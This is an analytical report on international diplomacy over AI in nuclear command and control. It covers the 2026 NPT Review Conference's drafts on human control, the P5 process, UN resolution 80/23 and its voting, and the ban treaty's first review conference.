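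From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear researchers, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The participants spent the first two days in panels and working groups. On the third, they launched the Rome Declaration, which over a dozen laureates signed (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

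*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for fail-safe reviews of how AI could manipulate those systems. It says AI developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models do not follow them. It also calls for nuclear disarmament and for mechanisms to allow a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI.

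The word "reckless" is convenient because people who disagree about AI in early warning can all oppose recklessness. But a treaty would need to say which uses are reckless, and nuclear-armed states would probably argue that theirs are not. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), by Pugwash, one of the organisers, notes that a similar problem, the difficulty of defining meaningful human control, came up repeatedly among the participants.

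The declaration also combines requests that appeal to different governments. A nuclear-armed state might accept a fail-safe review, which it could carry out alone, but would be unlikely to endorse a text that also demands the elimination of its arsenal within an agreed time frame. The previous year's Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), in Chicago, had about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts and concentrated on preventing nuclear war. Gryazin considers its proposals on human control and decision time more specific than those from Rome. The Rome meeting was larger and covered more subjects, which may have limited how detailed its proposals could be.

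Gryazin offers a more usable definition of human control. Leaders should at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the time and authority to ignore it. Engineers could help with most of that, but only governments can provide the time, by changing how quickly their forces are expected to respond.

### Has any of this reached official policy?

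Timing can make unofficial talks look more influential than they were. Before the P5 experts met, American officials had been pressing China for a statement on human control. The experts said that such a declaration ought to be achievable, and five months later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle. At their next roundtable, the experts merely welcomed the result. They also recommended fail-safe reviews after Congress had ordered one. In both cases, the experts may have been repeating ideas that officials had given them.

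If the P5 adopted one of the experts' more original proposals, that would be better evidence of their influence. The experts suggested adding AI terms to the P5's official glossary of nuclear terms and asking a group of experts attached to the P5 process to take up AI in NC3. In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that the official experts' dialogue still did not cover the subject. Neither the summaries nor the policy paper mentions a government decision that came out of the Normandy initiative.

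Unofficial talks have helped before. During the cold war, the Pugwash conferences brought together Soviet and Western scientists, and historians often credit those meetings with helping to persuade Soviet officials that missile defences could drive an arms race. That idea lay behind the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The influence is plausible because some of the Soviet scientists had access to their leaders, but those leaders also had military and economic reasons to sign.

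The history suggests that experts whom governments have approved may be useful even when they can't speak frankly. Chinese and Russian specialists often work for state institutions and may be unable to contradict official policy. American experts with government funding face milder pressures. But a minister is more likely to listen to someone close to the government. An independent critic may speak more freely in Geneva but have no one in government to report to at home.

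The Institute for Security and Technology has had direct access to American officers. Its staff discussed their findings on AI in NC3 at US Strategic Command's symposium in the summer of 2026 (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). That gives the research a route into policy, but attending the symposium does not show that anyone acted on it.

Some results may also become useful only when politics changes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues for preparing technical work on verification now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. If two leaders then wanted an agreement, their diplomats would save a lot of time by starting from definitions and tests that specialists on both sides had already examined. So a workshop may be worthwhile even if it changes no policy for ten years.

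Almost any workshop could also claim to meet this standard. Participants speak more freely when nobody will quote them, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they learned anything or told anyone in power. Organisers could publish their proposals immediately, as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy did, and ask participants a year or two later what they had passed on to officials and what came of it. They could do this without revealing who said what.

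## How have disputes between states affected the main nuclear forums?

Only governments can adopt the wording that experts draft on human control of nuclear weapons. The NPT Review Conference is the widest nuclear forum where they might do so, but it last agreed on a substantive document in 2010. The 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each failed to agree on one after a dispute unrelated to AI.

### One objection is enough

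A Review Conference lasts about four weeks. Delegates discuss how well states have complied with the treaty, then try to agree on a final document about what states should do next. If they fail to adopt one, no state's legal obligations change. But agreed commitments remain relevant for years, and in 2026 diplomats were still arguing over promises that governments had made in 2000 and 2010.

The conference adopts this document by consensus, and delegates treat it as a single package under the working rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). In the last week of the 2026 conference, delegates tried going through a draft one paragraph at a time, but had not finished the preamble after two full sessions. Elbahtimy thinks this method is bound to struggle because each state cares intensely about a few issues and wants to trade a concession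 on one for a gain on another.

Suppose a conference under the package rule has ten disputes, and delegates have a 90% chance of settling each one. If the disputes are independent, the chance of settling all ten is about 35% (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Adding a paragraph on AI, also with a 90% chance, lowers that to about 31%. The AI paragraph's own chance of adoption falls from 90% to 31%, because it now depends on the other ten disputes being settled too. Real disputes are not independent, since states trade them against each other and hostility between two governments can make several harder to settle at once. Even so, a proposal that almost everyone likes can easily fail because of the others in the package.

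Much of the bargaining happens in private. On the Tuesday of the final week in 2026, the conference president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, made the talks private and ended the broadcasts. Campaigners, researchers and international organisations had to leave, so when governments were deciding what to keep, no outside expert was there to explain how a warning system might fail.

### The failures of 2015 and 2022

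*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposal for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The proposal mattered most to Israel, which has never joined the NPT.

In 2022, after Russian troops had occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, Russia objected to the treaty conference's draft. Global Issues' *UN chief disappointed nuclear treaty conference ends without consensus* (2022) reports that Russia would not accept text about its control of Ukrainian nuclear facilities. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had brought their pledge on human control to the conference, and other delegates had called for regular dialogue on how emerging technologies might affect nuclear risks. Because of the dispute over the text on Ukraine, the treaty's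 members did not jointly endorse either idea.

Disputes between states disrupted the main nuclear forums before the debate about AI began. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, attributes the failure of the second review conference, in 1980, to disruption caused by Iran's revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes from the three recent failures that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

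That advice may overstate the importance of the regional disputes. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), Elbahtimy recalls that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. If many delegations had little enthusiasm for the text, removing the regional dispute might only have exposed another disagreement.

### What happened to the wording on AI in 2026

A meeting in the spring of 2025 was supposed to produce recommendations for the 2026 NPT conference but adopted none, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*. Governments did submit their own proposals, and the most detailed one on technology was the Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025), a working paper by 14 states without nuclear weapons. They included Germany, Japan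 and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection, so this was not a paper by opponents of nuclear deterrence.

The 14 states wanted the P5 to work out together how new technologies might affect their command systems, and to discuss this with other countries. They asked each nuclear-weapon state to commit to human control over nuclear use, to report regularly on what it was doing about the risks, and to carry out a fail-safe review if it had not done so. They also asked each to promise not to attack or interfere with another state's NC3. Human control was probably the easiest of these requests to meet, because four of the P5 had already affirmed it in some form. A promise not to interfere would have limited how armed forces could use cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

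The paper also called for more expertise from companies and civil society, and described how AI could help check compliance with treaties. Because it was not purely negative about AI, technologically ambitious states might have found it easier to accept.

Viet's first draft included versions of some of these ideas. He circulated it in the second week, unusually early, to give delegates more time to negotiate. The wording on human control and AI then changed as follows.

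| Draft | Date in May 2026 | Human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Human control kept; AI now named as a particular risk |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | "Full and effective" human control at all times; measures against the risks of AI |
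| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Nothing on human control; "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" as one possible topic for discussion |
| Rev. 4 | 22 May | Nothing on human control; the general phrase about emerging technologies kept |

The wording on AI grew stronger during the first two weeks of drafting. Several states complained that the zero draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Viet responded by naming AI in the next version (Arms Control Association, *Into the Final Week*). In Rev. 3, however, he removed every explicit reference to human control. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, expected the removal to satisfy states that did not want binding constraints on military AI, though a conference document would not have been legally binding.

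*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, as a supporter of the reference, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia argued that states could not delegate a decision on nuclear use to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the wording in earlier drafts, but this is a commentator's account of talks that were partly closed, so other governments may have objected more quietly.

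Sethi and Samudra infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control open as a bargaining chip. This might be true of Russia, but it is less plausible for the other four P5 members, which had already affirmed the principle and would gain little by bargaining over it. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, but the commitments they describe were about reducing the number and role of nuclear weapons.

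It seems more likely that Viet, as president, was trying to save the document by shortening it and needed Russia's consent on matters that other governments cared about more. Between Rev. 2 and Rev. 3, he cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, dropping one that expressed grave concern about nuclear facilities in Ukraine. In Rev. 4 he dropped paragraphs on Zaporizhzhia and North Korea's weapons, apparently because of Russian objections. With so many of those objections to deal with, he could give up a sentence on human control as a fairly minor concession. If that is what happened, the war in Ukraine damaged the AI wording even though nobody had linked the two subjects.

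Even the general phrase about emerging technologies would have given any state an agreed basis for raising AI with the nuclear powers, but it was in the same package as a sentence about Iran.

### The sentence about Iran

The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran wanted the conference to criticise the attacks, and the American delegation wanted it to criticise Iran, which the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found in breach of its inspection agreement. Rev. 4 included the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", in brackets because delegates had not agreed on it. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran, while Iran rejected the sentence and resented the loss of earlier language about the attacks.

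Viet circulated Rev. 4 around midnight and gave up on it in the early evening of the same day. He chose not to put the text to the conference, which would have made the objectors block it in public, and told reporters that "no one blocked consensus" because there had been none. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the American delegate nevertheless accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, while Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of aggression.

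The wording on AI failed twice. Viet removed the strong version a day before the end, after Russia objected to that wording in particular, and the dispute over Iran then blocked the weak version along with everything else. Only the second failure clearly fits the claim by Su and colleagues that political strife in nuclear forums gets in the way. But even if Russia had accepted the wording on human control, the dispute over Iran would have blocked it a day later.

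The treaty's members will not hold another Review Conference until 2031, and preparatory meetings begin in 2028.

### The P5 process

The P5 can meet without the other members of the treaty. Britain proposed these meetings in 2008 so that the five could build confidence in one another and discuss their obligation to disarm. It hosted the first conference in London the following year, though the Arms Control Association has dated the process to 2007 and, in a later article, to 2010. Senior officials attend some meetings and technical experts attend others, but the heads of government have never met in this format.

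The best-known result of the P5 process is a joint statement of January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. The process lost momentum and for the next few years continued mainly through low-profile meetings of experts. During this period, the United States tried to open a discussion of AI with Jake Sullivan's proposal for a shared pledge on human control, but the effort stalled.

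That failure may have mattered in New York. Viet moved the 2022 sentence about nuclear war from the preamble to the first operative paragraph of Rev. 3, and it seems to have caused no trouble there because all five states had already signed it. A P5 statement on human control could have helped a sentence on that subject in the same way, because Russia would have found it awkward to dismiss as unnecessary a sentence it had already signed.

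Officials of the five met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, on the margins of the General Assembly's First Committee. Several diplomats told the Arms Control Association anonymously that the meeting was meant to help the five better understand one another's nuclear doctrines and postures. When the association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, published its account in November, none of the five governments had described what they discussed or agreed. France, which was chairing the process, had announced an agenda in April that covered strategic risks, the production of nuclear material, the test-ban treaty and a future security framework. The officials may have discussed AI under "strategic risks", but the French foreign minister did not name it.

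The officials also had little goodwill to work with that week. In a public presentation on 8 October, the American assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and Russia of earlier ones. Several diplomats called the presentation confrontational. Because the five meet in private, they can keep talking during public disputes like this one, but the other members of the treaty cannot know whether anyone has raised their concerns about AI.

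### The breaks between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Putin started a strategic stability dialogue in June 2021. Within a few months it had two working groups, one on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". That group would have been a natural place to discuss software that could find missile launchers or disrupt a warning system. The United States ended the dialogue after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, before the group had produced anything.

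The New START treaty outlasted the dialogue by four years. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections, data exchanges and a commission for settling technical complaints. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Sethi and Samudra, its expiry left American and Russian strategic forces without binding limits for the first time in over fifty years.

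New START, which has expired, had no rules on AI, but its inspections and data exchanges gave each side a fairly reliable picture of the other's forces. Without them, both have to depend more on their own intelligence, which gives them another reason to use AI to sort satellite images and intercepted signals. They have also lost a commission in which officers and engineers from the two countries were used to dealing with each other's technical questions.

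New START then became another subject of dispute at the Review Conference. In his zero draft, Viet called for negotiations on a successor. In Rev. 1 and Rev. 2, he asked the United States and Russia to keep to the old limits voluntarily, which Russia had offered to do for a year. The American delegation maintained that the bilateral framework was out of date, and Viet deleted all mention of it from Rev. 3, where he also removed the language on human control. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), a paper by 12 states, illustrates the competition for attention. New START's expiry has its own paragraph, while "potentially disruptive new technologies" share one line with cyber capabilities in a list of 11 ways to reduce risk.

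China and the United States held a rare round of arms-control talks in November 2023, but no second round followed. In July 2024 China announced that it had suspended the consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If that was the real reason, this is as clear a case as any of an unrelated dispute halting nuclear talks. But China gave a different reason in April 2026, when its director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, rejected American proposals for multilateral talks. He accused "a certain country" with the largest arsenal of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said that China had "no interest" in such talks. The differing reasons suggest that China may simply not want to discuss its nuclear forces while it is expanding them.

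The United States and China still had some contact after the channel closed. Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on human control in November 2024, and American officials said in September 2026 that the two countries had been quietly discussing China's arsenal. Leaders can agree on such a statement without a standing dialogue, but specialists need to meet repeatedly to work out which systems it covers, and the breaks in both relationships have made those meetings harder to arrange.

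### Should diplomats put AI on the agenda at all?

In July 2024, almost all the delegates preparing for the Review Conference called for more discussion of AI. Many hoped that a shared interest in avoiding accidents would revive diplomacy between states that agreed on little else. Rand, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace the following month, thought they should hesitate because general talk about AI might take time from other nuclear problems and might become tied to existing disputes, making both harder to solve. The harm would be greatest when states most needed their remaining consensus.

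Rand proposes that governments discuss AI and nuclear risk in a separate forum, modelled on the group of government experts that has discussed autonomous weapons for years. AI specialists could take part. Members would begin with narrow uses, such as analysing satellite images to verify an agreement, and leave AI in nuclear command until later. They would then take their findings to the NPT meetings and the P5. States could not block this forum over a dispute about Iran, but it would not guarantee progress. Rand admits that the group on autonomous weapons has still not agreed on a definition of its subject.

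Others see more danger in leaving AI out. The 14 states of the Stockholm Initiative warned that new technologies could make nuclear use more likely through accidents, escalation or unauthorised action, and these risks exist whether or not relations improve. SIPRI argues for continuing work on human control and turning shared concerns into standards, and suggests doing so through REAIM and the working groups of the American-founded Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) told the Nobel laureates' assembly near Rome that it was right to treat AI and nuclear weapons as connected problems. If diplomats keep AI out of the NPT until relations improve, armed forces will be buying AI software while diplomats may have to wait until 2031 for their next chance to agree on anything there.

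The 2026 conference supports part of Rand's argument, since discussing AI there neither revived diplomacy nor produced an agreed text. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, despite growing debate about it.

There is little sign, though, that AI weakened the consensus. No delegation appears to have threatened to reject the document for including or omitting human control. In the invented example, the fall from 35% to 31% happens only if a delegation is willing to block the package over AI. Viet could delete the paragraph without losing any delegation's support, so it took up only a few hours of debate. The conference's older disputes instead damaged the wording on AI. Rand's warning could still come true if supporters of human control grow frustrated and make it a condition of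 their consent in 2031.

Rand's separate forum would have been another way to address the risk, but governments do not appear to have created one for AI and nuclear weapons in the two years after the article. Until they do, keeping AI out of the existing forums mostly means that governments do not discuss it with each other. A sentence about AI in a final document would not have slowed any military programme, but the debate in New York did at least bring Russia's objection into the open, which the confidential P5 process had not done.

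One possible compromise is to begin with uses of AI that nobody fears. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, expected resistance to discussing nuclear command and recommended starting with the benefits of AI for IAEA safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Rand's satellite images are a similar idea. Both are more practical than another general debate, but safeguards are also contentious. The dispute that ended the 2026 conference was largely about Iran's compliance with them. If an AI program flagged a suspicious building in Iran, Iranian diplomats would want to know who had trained the program and on what data, and American diplomats would probably cite the result.

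## Why do other states distrust talks led by the five recognised nuclear powers?

The P5 might find it easier to agree on AI among themselves than in a conference of nearly every government. But an agreement among the five would leave out the other four nuclear-armed states and the roughly 180 countries without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives five states a status it denies them, while many countries without nuclear weapons suspect the five of wanting to keep theirs permanently.

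### The four outside the NPT

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could join the NPT only as states without nuclear weapons, so they would have to disarm first. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of a debate on 30 October, India's delegate ruled that out. Pakistan's delegate called the treaty "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and said that the conclusions of its review conferences did not bind Pakistan. So even if the 2026 review conference had agreed on wording about human control, Pakistan could have ignored it.

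A rule that binds only the P5 could put some of them at a disadvantage. Suppose the five agreed not to use AI to track mobile missile launchers. China would have to stop tracking Indian launchers this way, but India could keep tracking Chinese ones. The United States would have the same problem with North Korea. Britain and France would lose less, since neither has a nuclear-armed neighbour outside the P5.

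This worry makes sense for limits on useful military software, but much less for a promise that a person will decide whether to launch. If China promised that and India did not, India would gain no obvious advantage, because China would still have the same missiles and sensors. The absence of the other four nuclear-armed states is therefore a poor reason for the P5 to refuse a pledge on human control.

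Inviting the four to join the P5's talks would cause other difficulties. A seat for North Korea would look like a reward for leaving the NPT and building a bomb, and South Korea and Japan would probably object. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so its diplomats could hardly explain who controls them. North Korea's delegate told the October meeting that no resolution should question his country's nuclear status, which is now written into its constitution.

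None of the four has published a detailed policy on AI in nuclear command. Pakistan has come closest, by endorsing the REAIM wording on human control. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes a paper that India submitted to the UN in October 2025. India's paper proposed five principles for trustworthy military AI (reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy) and called human judgement and oversight essential. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because its politicians keep tight control of the weapons and its military AI industry is young. This reading is reasonable, but it comes from outside the government. The article also urges India to upgrade its command system and warns against rigid doctrine, so ORF evidently thinks the policy could change.

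### Countries with no seat

A nuclear war would also harm countries that had no part in it. Fallout crosses borders, and smoke from burning cities could cool the climate enough to ruin harvests on other continents. Countries such as Brazil and Nigeria have no seat in the P5 process. If a faulty warning program started a nuclear war, their farmers might go hungry because of software their governments had never been allowed to ask about.

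Some of them also have bad memories of being told that nuclear activities were safe. Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons in what is now Kiribati, and the Soviet Union tested hundreds in Kazakhstan. In 2025 Kiribati and Kazakhstan proposed a UN meeting on help for victims of nuclear tests, and the General Assembly approved it by 170 votes to 4. France declined to support the proposal, saying it made claims about the effects of testing without citing conclusive studies. Russia objected that the text treated states that had tested on their own territory the same as those that had tested in distant colonies. That distinction favours Russia, because Kazakhstan was Soviet territory at the time, but it is unlikely to comfort people who lived near the test site. Governments with this history have some reason to doubt that nuclear powers would give their safety enough weight in a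 private meeting.

### Does risk reduction get in the way of disarmament?

Many countries without nuclear weapons welcome steps that make an accidental war less likely, but some worry that rules for running a nuclear arsenal safely imply that there is an acceptable way to have one. Britain, France and the United States put their 2022 pledge on human control in a paper about "responsible practices" for nuclear-weapon states, and India calls itself a responsible nuclear-weapon state. Equatorial Guinea's delegate said that no nuclear weapon is responsible or acceptable, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript.

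Critics also fear that risk reduction will replace disarmament. In the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members, including the P5, promised to pursue disarmament. A government that has done little to disarm can point to a new hotline or a pledge about AI as evidence of progress. In October 2025, South Africa objected to a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament because it attached conditions to disarming. South Africa argued that this justified keeping nuclear deterrence and gave the nuclear powers "a free pass". Austria complained that the step-by-step approach had been stuck on its first step for nearly two decades. Neither country was discussing AI, but a pledge on human control is the kind of modest step they distrust.

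The usual reply is that nuclear weapons will exist for years whatever diplomats do, and that everyone is safer if they do not go off by mistake. Some invented figures show when this is right. If the risk of an accidental nuclear war is 1% a year and disarmament takes 30 years, the chance of such a war before the weapons are gone is about 26%. A measure that halved the yearly risk would lower this to about 14%. If, as critics argue, the measure also delayed disarmament because governments felt less pressure to act, the delay would have to last another 30 years to cancel out the benefit.

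If a weaker measure, such as a vague pledge, cut the yearly risk by only a tenth, a delay to disarmament of just over three years would cancel the benefit. The critics' case is therefore stronger against symbolic promises than against measures that change how a warning system works. It also depends on whether disarmament is under way. All nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening their arsenals in 2025, so there was little disarmament to delay. Critics could reply that decades of settling for small steps are part of the reason.

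Some governments take a middle position, that risk reduction and disarmament can proceed together. Australia told the October meeting that reducing nuclear risk "goes hand in hand" with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and building pathways to their elimination. Mexico took a similar view when it proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, arguing that states should insist on human control until the weapons are gone.

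### What Mexico's resolution asks for

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 on what became the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23. The resolution has four operative paragraphs. The first "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The second urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that their systems will remain under human control and will not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they are carrying this out, without harming national security. The third calls for states to work out common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament bodies, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda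 for 2026.

To reassure supporters of disarmament, the resolution says that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament and uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times in two pages. Mexico also sought to reassure the nuclear powers by noting the pledges that some of them had already made and by proposing no new institution or extra spending.

The request to publish a policy is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which in the NPT means only the P5, so India or Israel could argue that it does not apply to them. They could not argue this about the demand for human control, because it covers nuclear weapons in general.

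That demand is also broader than some earlier promises. In 2024 China and the United States spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of the whole command system, which could include a program that only chooses the best radio link for an order. A government could therefore object to the resolution even if it sincerely promised never to let a machine launch a missile.

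### How the nine voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pakistan, India and China abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

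The reasons in the table come from the October transcript and from Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Israel or North Korea among the delegations that explained their votes on the text.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
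| United States, France, United Kingdom | Against | The text left out the benefits AI could have for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Premature; states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss it |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No explanation listed |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the Western objection |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how states run and disclose their systems |
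| India | Abstained | Gave an explanation after the vote |

The Western objection has some basis. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for checking and supporting disarmament. It does not mention the hope that better software could prevent false alarms. Japan, an American ally, abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. But Australia, another American ally, made the same criticism and voted in favour, so the omission did not necessarily decide anyone's vote.

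Russia's explanation was the most detailed. Its delegate said that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to different readings. This is a fair point, and supporters of the resolution had noticed the same gap. Switzerland, for example, voted in favour but said that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. Russia's other argument is less convincing. It wanted the discussion to take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, yet it had already declined the P5 pledge that the United States proposed, so it may simply not want a commitment.

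Pakistan's complaint is different because Pakistan wants a wider discussion. The Indian missiles that landed near its command centres in May 2025 carried conventional warheads, so a rule about nuclear command would not have covered them. Pakistan therefore has good reason to want talks on how AI in conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. The P5 process is poorly suited to those talks because neither India nor Pakistan belongs to it.

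France and Britain voted against a resolution that approvingly quotes their own promise of human control, so a vote against it is weak evidence that a government wants to automate its nuclear forces. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers opposed it because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how they should behave. That is plausible, although they may also have objected to how broad its demand was.

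A second vote on the same day helps separate objections to the nuclear text from objections to UN action on AI in general. A general resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions. France, Britain, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed the general one nor abstained, so their difficulty seems to have been with the nuclear text itself. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the American delegation feared that the general resolution would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, before President Trump took office. Its opposition to the nuclear text may therefore owe as much to the new administration's views on regulating AI as to its nuclear policy.

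Mexico's compromises did not win over any of the nine. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". The compromises did help with other states, such as Switzerland, which praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced during the consultations.

The Assembly's annual resolution supporting the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, passed that day by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution had almost the same number of supporters but only a fifth as many opponents. Japan, for example, opposed the resolution on the ban treaty but abstained on the AI one. Many governments that reject a ban on nuclear weapons evidently have little or no objection when other countries ask for human control of them.

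The 2026 agenda item lets any country propose a follow-up but does not require anyone to do so. Even this modest step was contentious. When the Assembly voted separately on the paragraph that created the item, 104 states were in favour, 8 were against and 44 abstained.

### The ban treaty's first review conference

The TPNW's members held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. The Associated Press reports that 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty joined the 75 members, along with 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. In their final declaration, the members called on those nine to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI and other new technologies in nuclear command.

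Seven months earlier, the NPT conference had ended without a document. The ban treaty's members could agree more easily because none of them has nuclear weapons, so none would have to change a command system. Their call was therefore clearer than anything the NPT was likely to produce, but the governments it addressed had taken no part in writing it and had not promised to follow it.

The boycott is unsurprising, since France regards the TPNW as incompatible with the NPT, and Pakistan says the TPNW ignores the security needs of states that rely on nuclear deterrence. If either had attended, even as an observer, the other delegates would have spent much of the week urging it to disarm. But the boycott also meant that nobody was there to explain why a broad demand for human control might be hard to apply to a warning system.

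Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. In the days before it, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had widened its compensation for test victims. She said both governments knew that the conference would discuss the issue. The timing fits her claim, but veterans and islanders had been campaigning for years, and Parke has an interest in showing that the treaty works. Both examples also concern compensation for past harm, which is much easier to concede than a limit on how nuclear forces operate.

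### What a text can do without the states it addresses

Neither the resolution nor the declaration can oblige a nuclear-armed state to do anything, although the resolution contains the word "demands". The TPNW binds only its members, which have promised not to help anyone make or possess nuclear weapons. That promise could in principle stop a company on their territory from supplying software for nuclear command, but it has little practical effect on AI because the leading AI companies are nearly all based in nuclear-armed states.

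Texts like these can still make governments explain themselves. Before the vote in 2025, Russia had said little in public about why it would not endorse human control. Afterwards, other countries knew that it objected to the lack of definitions, and a government that took the objection seriously could propose some. The request to publish national policies works similarly. A member of parliament in London or Paris can ask whether the government has a policy on AI in nuclear command and, if so, why it has not published it, but nobody in North Korea can ask this of their government.

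The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is often cited as a precedent for influencing states that don't join a treaty. The United States never joined but largely stopped using such mines for decades. In 2024 it sent some to Ukraine, and by the end of 2025 several European members were planning to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Outsiders seem most willing to respect a norm when they have little use for what it forbids, and the norm can weaken quickly when they feel threatened. By that reasoning, a norm against letting machines launch nuclear weapons has a fair chance of being respected, since few commanders want to give up that decision. Outsiders would be much less likely to respect a norm that restricted AI in early warning.

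Absent states can also refuse to recognise work done without them. In the same session, the General Assembly voted 170 to 2 to set up a group of experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament. Russia said that it would not take part, that it would disregard the group's findings in any future negotiation, and that the parties would then have to start again. The United States also opposed the group, mainly because of its cost. If countries without nuclear weapons wrote a definition of human control on their own, nuclear-armed states might well reject it in the same way.

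## What have rival nuclear powers agreed on despite the obstacles?

Nuclear-armed states have been more willing to accept promises about AI that they wrote themselves. Most of what they have accepted is a version of one idea, that a person should control the use of nuclear weapons. How much they have promised depends on the wording, which has varied from one occasion to another.

### The human-control promise, 2022 to 2024

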